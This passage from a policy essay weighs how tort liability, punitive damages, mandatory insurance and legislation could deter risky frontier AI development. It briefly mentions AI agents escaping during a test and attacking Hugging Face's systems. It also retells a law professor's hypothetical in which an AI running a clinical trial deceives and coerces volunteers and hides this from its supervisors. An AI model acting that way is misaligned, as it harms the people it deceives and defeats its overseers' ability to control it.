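Even that figure assumes that the victims can sue. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that nobody can sue after human extinction. The damages from a much smaller disaster could also bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Liability is therefore weakest against the outcomes that worry pause advocates most, though the people who run AI companies have reasons other than liability to avoid killing everyone.

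### What negligence law already covers

Existing law applies broadly to harms short of a catastrophe. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains that law to developers and policymakers. Its key findings, reprinted in the blog post *AI Liability* (2024), start from the general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. Developers have this duty even if no legislature passes an AI law. It applies when they store and test a model as well as when they release it, so a company that lets agents escape during a test can't defend itself by saying it hadn't sold anything yet.

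Courts judge reasonable care partly by what the rest of the industry does. If most developers check their models for dangerous capabilities, one that doesn't is more likely to lose a negligence suit. Campaigners and cautious companies can therefore raise the legal standard by developing better safety procedures, publishing them and getting industry bodies to adopt them. Comparing a developer with its peers helps less when every developer neglects the same precaution.

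It's harder to predict whether a developer will be liable when somebody else misuses its model. Most American courts will hold a company liable for carelessly enabling another person's crime if the crime was reasonably foreseeable, but some require it to have been especially easy to foresee. Public debate about AI misuse makes such crimes look foreseeable, but many of the feared crimes have never happened, which makes them look less so.

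Weil thinks negligence law also leaves out the most important decision, whether to build the model at all. A court would consider only how carefully the company built it. He writes in Noema that if he runs someone over in his SUV, the court won't ask whether he needed such a large vehicle. By the same reasoning, a developer that does all the standard testing will probably escape liability when someone gets around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

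Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case, a judge said that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without substantial risk to others. A jury could likewise find that a careful company would not have released a model at all. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behavior. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI does in the Raine case.

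He seems to be right about what a jury may decide. A verdict like that would almost amount to a finding that the model should not exist, but a jury could reach it only after somebody had been hurt.

### Strict liability and the company with nothing left to lose

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil would prefer strict liability for frontier AI development, similar to the liability that already covers what the law calls abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger has to pay for the injuries that result, however careful he was. A company that didn't know how to make its next model safe would have a financial reason to wait, since it couldn't escape liability by showing that it had followed standard practice.

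Courts may not agree that developing AI is an abnormally dangerous activity. An activity qualifies partly because it is uncommon, and AI development becomes more common as more companies release similar models. It's also hard to say which abilities would make a model abnormally dangerous. A model that can carry out a whole attack on a power grid looks abnormally dangerous, but one that only finds flaws in computer code may help defenders more than attackers. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would make the developer pay for the attacks without giving it credit for helping defenders.

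He also argues that strict liability works badly when a company could go bankrupt. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programs for a model that might cause $200 billion in damage. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | What the company expects to pay in damages under strict liability |
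|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive program is by far the best for society, counting both the cost of the program and the harm. But the company chooses the basic program, because the program's cost plus the damages the company expects to pay come to $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced program and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

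Under a negligence rule, the company pays no damages if it took reasonable care. If a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable, that program costs the company $50 million in total and is a better choice financially than the basic one. Ramakrishnan concludes that this rule gives the company a significant incentive to choose either of the better programs. On his own figures, however, the incentive is too weak to make the company choose the comprehensive program, which is the best one. That program costs $200 million even if the company never pays damages, so choosing the basic program and risking bankruptcy would still be cheaper.

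### Charging for the disaster that almost happened

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) accepts that a court can't collect damages for a catastrophe after it happens. He therefore proposes collecting them earlier, when a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The company would pay punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe it risked.

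In his example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using such a system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

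0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

That comes to $20 million in punitive damages per participant, on top of the $100,000. A developer that expected awards like this would have to account for the cost of a catastrophe before one happened, while the potential victims could still sue.

The July attack on Hugging Face resembles the kind of accident Weil has in mind. Under his rule, Hugging Face could have claimed damages for what OpenAI's agents did to its systems and for what similar agents might have done elsewhere.

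American law doesn't allow this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil admits that most victims of AI accidents couldn't prove either. He also knows of no precedent for basing punitive damages on injuries that never happened. He thinks state courts have the power to change both rules but that legislatures are more likely to.

The Constitution is a bigger obstacle, because a state legislature can't change it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In Weil's example, they are 200 times the compensation. In 2007, in a case brought by an Oregon smoker's widow, the Court ruled that a jury may not punish Philip Morris for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of Weil's $2 billion is for potential harm to people outside the lawsuit, none of whom has been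 hurt.

He has some support from a 1993 case, in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. But that loss would have fallen on the same victim. A government that wanted to charge developers for endangering everybody might do better to collect a fee directly. The insurance researcher Cristian Trout has proposed a similar plan, in which the government would insure disasters too large for private insurers and charge developers according to the risk.

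A jury awarding damages also has to estimate the risk. If the jury in the clinical trial case had settled on 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award would have been $200 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of it, and that a jury at least gets to see how one system failed. That's a fair answer, but a regulator can require secure testing without choosing a number.

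The right award also depends on how often a risky decision leads to a lawsuit. An award of $2 billion is correct if every deployment of this kind causes an accident. If only one in ten does, the award must be $20 billion for the company to expect the same cost in advance. In the example that opened this section, the correct charge would be at least $1 trillion, everything the company has. Weil's method can handle a small chance of a very large disaster, but the original problem returns when the chance or the disaster is big enough.

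Weil's proposal also fails if no small accidents come before the large one, as he concedes. He also acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without making a large one less likely. He would adjust the award according to whether the precautions that prevent small accidents also tend to prevent large ones. That is sensible in principle, but the jury would have to estimate another number.

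Weil also suggests that a legislature could require developers to carry liability insurance in proportion to how dangerous their models might be, starting before training. A company could then train a model only after persuading an insurer to sell it an affordable policy. This comes closer to a pause, and it would restrain a reckless company before anyone was hurt.

### The bargain that nuclear power got

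*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) wants AI developers to accept a similar arrangement for accidents that cause a catastrophe or easily could have.

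Developers would be strictly liable up to a limit, and they would have to buy insurance up to that limit. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, not its suppliers or customers.

A limit on liability can leave victims better off if the law also requires insurance, because a company's assets already limit what it can pay. If a developer has $5 billion and must carry $20 billion of insurance, victims can collect more than they could from an unlimited claim against the company alone. Insurance premiums also make developers pay now for a possible future disaster. Trout expects this to correct the optimism of the most successful developers, who may have got ahead because they underestimated the risks.

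Trout doubts that raising the limit far beyond about $200 billion would make companies more careful. He thinks they would just do less, which someone who wants a pause on AI development would see as a benefit.

Nuclear insurers also inspect the plants they cover. Because they pool their money to provide enough coverage, they don't have to worry that a competitor will win customers by asking fewer questions. The industry has its own inspection body too, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It once got a utility's two top executives fired by showing the utility's board and the federal regulator the warnings the executives had ignored.

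Weil thinks the comparison with nuclear power fails because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe and regulators can write the rules, while nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI. He says no rules short of a global ban on developing models above some level of capability could ensure safety. Without such rules, limiting liability would put the risk of the worst accidents on the public. The political scientist Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, similarly questions why public money should stand behind a private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good.

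Weil also blames strict regulation, tightened from 1974, for almost stopping the growth of nuclear power. If he is right, the industry's history gives advocates of an AI pause more reason to want a regulator than an insurer.

### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make people less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that insurers reduce harm only when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks, make it pay part of each loss, or refuse to insure it. But insurers competing for customers may set premiums too low, accept a completed checklist as proof of safety, or even help a client hide information. They then spread the cost of accidents without preventing many.

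Trout expects insurers to do most good with rare catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer. A company whose chatbot invents facts will lose business, so it has a reason to fix the problem anyway. Customers can't punish it in the same way for a small chance of disaster. He therefore wants a narrow law that makes the few leading developers buy catastrophe coverage from one specialized insurer, preferably one that they own together and that can inspect them all. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it owned by itself, since it would then just be insuring itself. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer.)

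Private insurers can cover only a small amount relative to the sums at stake in frontier AI. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage. In 2025, he thought that Google or Microsoft could pay that much themselves, that many startups couldn't, and that OpenAI might not be able to. Florida has since valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion. A $20 billion policy would be less than 3 percent of that, so it would add little to what OpenAI already stands to lose.

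To his own surprise, Trout came to worry more about the race among developers than about their limited assets. He guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if each of their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, damages may do little to deter developers. A chief executive who believes that whoever wins the race will shape the future of humanity may not care much about a liability that only affects his company's balance sheet.

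Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. By late 2025 they were writing AI exclusions into more policies, and the insurance data company Verisk was preparing standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability coverage. Most policies already excluded war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover some of the worst AI accidents. Asbestos companies had to carry the risk themselves after their insurers excluded it, and an AI developer could do the same and continue training.

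Mandatory insurance would change that, because a developer that nobody would insure would have to stop, even if no judge had decided that its model was too dangerous. However, the developer would probably ask legislators to reduce the requirement or have the government provide the coverage. Congress helped nuclear power in 1957 for much the same reason, and AI companies have more money to spend on lobbying.

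### What Anthropic paid for

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. That came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. That June, Judge William Alsup had ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which copyright law permits without the author's consent. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them, but not to build a permanent library of pirated copies.

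In the settlement, Anthropic paid for how it had obtained the books. It had to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models and could continue training new ones on books it obtained legally.

Anthropic had faced a much larger bill. Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was willful:

480,000 × $150,000 = $72 billion

A funding round announced in the same week as the settlement valued Anthropic at $183 billion, which was more than the maximum damages. But the maximum was more than five times the $13 billion that the round raised, and Anthropic might have struggled to find that much cash. The authors settled for about 2 percent of the maximum and avoided the risk of losing on appeal.

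Anthropic's revenue was running at a little over $5 billion a year when the company settled, so the $1.5 billion payment equaled less than four months of revenue. By the end of July 2026, its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to a source who spoke to Reuters. At that rate, it takes in $1.5 billion in a little over eight days, although most of that isn't profit.

Development didn't visibly slow. In April 2026, Anthropic said a new model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The lawsuit was about how developers get their books, and it gave them a good reason to buy them. If Alsup had ruled that training itself was illegal, the authors would have had far more power over Anthropic's next model.

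### How legislators could change liability

Congress could remove many of these claims. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft federal legislation to override them. The order can't abolish a state's negligence law by itself.

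A federal statute could block damages suits against AI developers, though much would depend on its wording. As *Cipollone* showed with cigarette warnings, a law that displaces state "requirements" can also block some damages claims. Congress could instead bar the suits directly, as it did for gun makers.

Members of Congress have introduced bills to expand AI developers' liability and to limit it. In 2025, senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects in them. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, provided the developers publish information about how the models work.

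California has done more to preserve liability than to limit it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses two of its recent laws. AB 316, which the nonprofits cite in their suit, stops a company from blaming its AI's autonomy. SB 53 requires frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents. These requirements should help plaintiffs, who can compare what a company did with what it said it would do.

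A third California bill, SB 813, shows how a state might offer developers legal protection in return for taking more care. As introduced in 2025, it would have let approved private organizations certify AI models and given certified developers added protection against injury claims. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but once certified, they would have had less reason to look for dangers the certifier had missed. The bill's effect on safety would therefore have depended heavily on how demanding the certifier was.

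The European Union is making it easier to sue. It never adopted a proposed AI Liability Directive, but its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim for injury or damaged property without proving carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that the victim would have great difficulty proving a defect, the court can presume one, although the company may try to disprove it.

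These rules largely settle whether ChatGPT is a product, a question OpenAI is disputing in San Francisco. They don't help when a company can't pay damages, and because they apply only to products on the market, they give nobody a claim over a model still in training.

### Would liability stop useful work or move it abroad?

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball warns that tort liability could bring America's most dynamic industry to a halt. He argues that software companies have rarely faced such liability, partly because most tort claims concern physical harm and partly because there is no agreed standard for careful software development. Yao adds that unpredictable liability may discourage innovation or drive companies to places with looser rules.

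Weil answers that liability, properly applied, discourages only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. If a model does a great deal of good that its developer can't charge for, the government can subsidize that work directly. Excusing every developer from liability for part of the harm it causes would be a poor way to support such work, since it would reward dangerous projects along with useful ones. He also thinks regulation would hold back at least as much innovation for the same reduction in risk.

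Whether damages can deter a frontier AI developer depends on courts getting the amounts roughly right. Ramakrishnan is more worried about overdeterrence, because juries make mistakes and even careful companies have to pay lawyers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) proposes a compromise, with strict liability for some AI harms, required insurance for some uses, and possibly lighter rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

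Economic theory gives some support to both sides. In Chen et al.'s model of AI-powered products, society can gain when companies have to pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents, even if they do less research as a result. But for extreme risks, liability alone can't produce the best outcome, and regulation that limits the risk directly may do better. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks the fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers. He wants the government or independent experts to check that developers do both.

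Moving abroad would only partly protect a developer from liability. Which state's or country's law applies depends partly on where the harm happens, so a company that trains its model overseas can still face an American lawsuit if the model injures Americans. A company that wants American customers will probably keep assets in the United States that a court can reach, but collecting from a foreign developer with no assets there is much harder. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts it's feasible.

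Damages also can't address one of the main ways competition makes AI dangerous. Weil imagines that Meta releases a model openly and Chinese developers learn enough from it to move closer to the frontier. OpenAI feels the pressure, takes less care and releases something that hurts people. The victims could sue OpenAI, but no court would make Meta pay for causing OpenAI to hurry.
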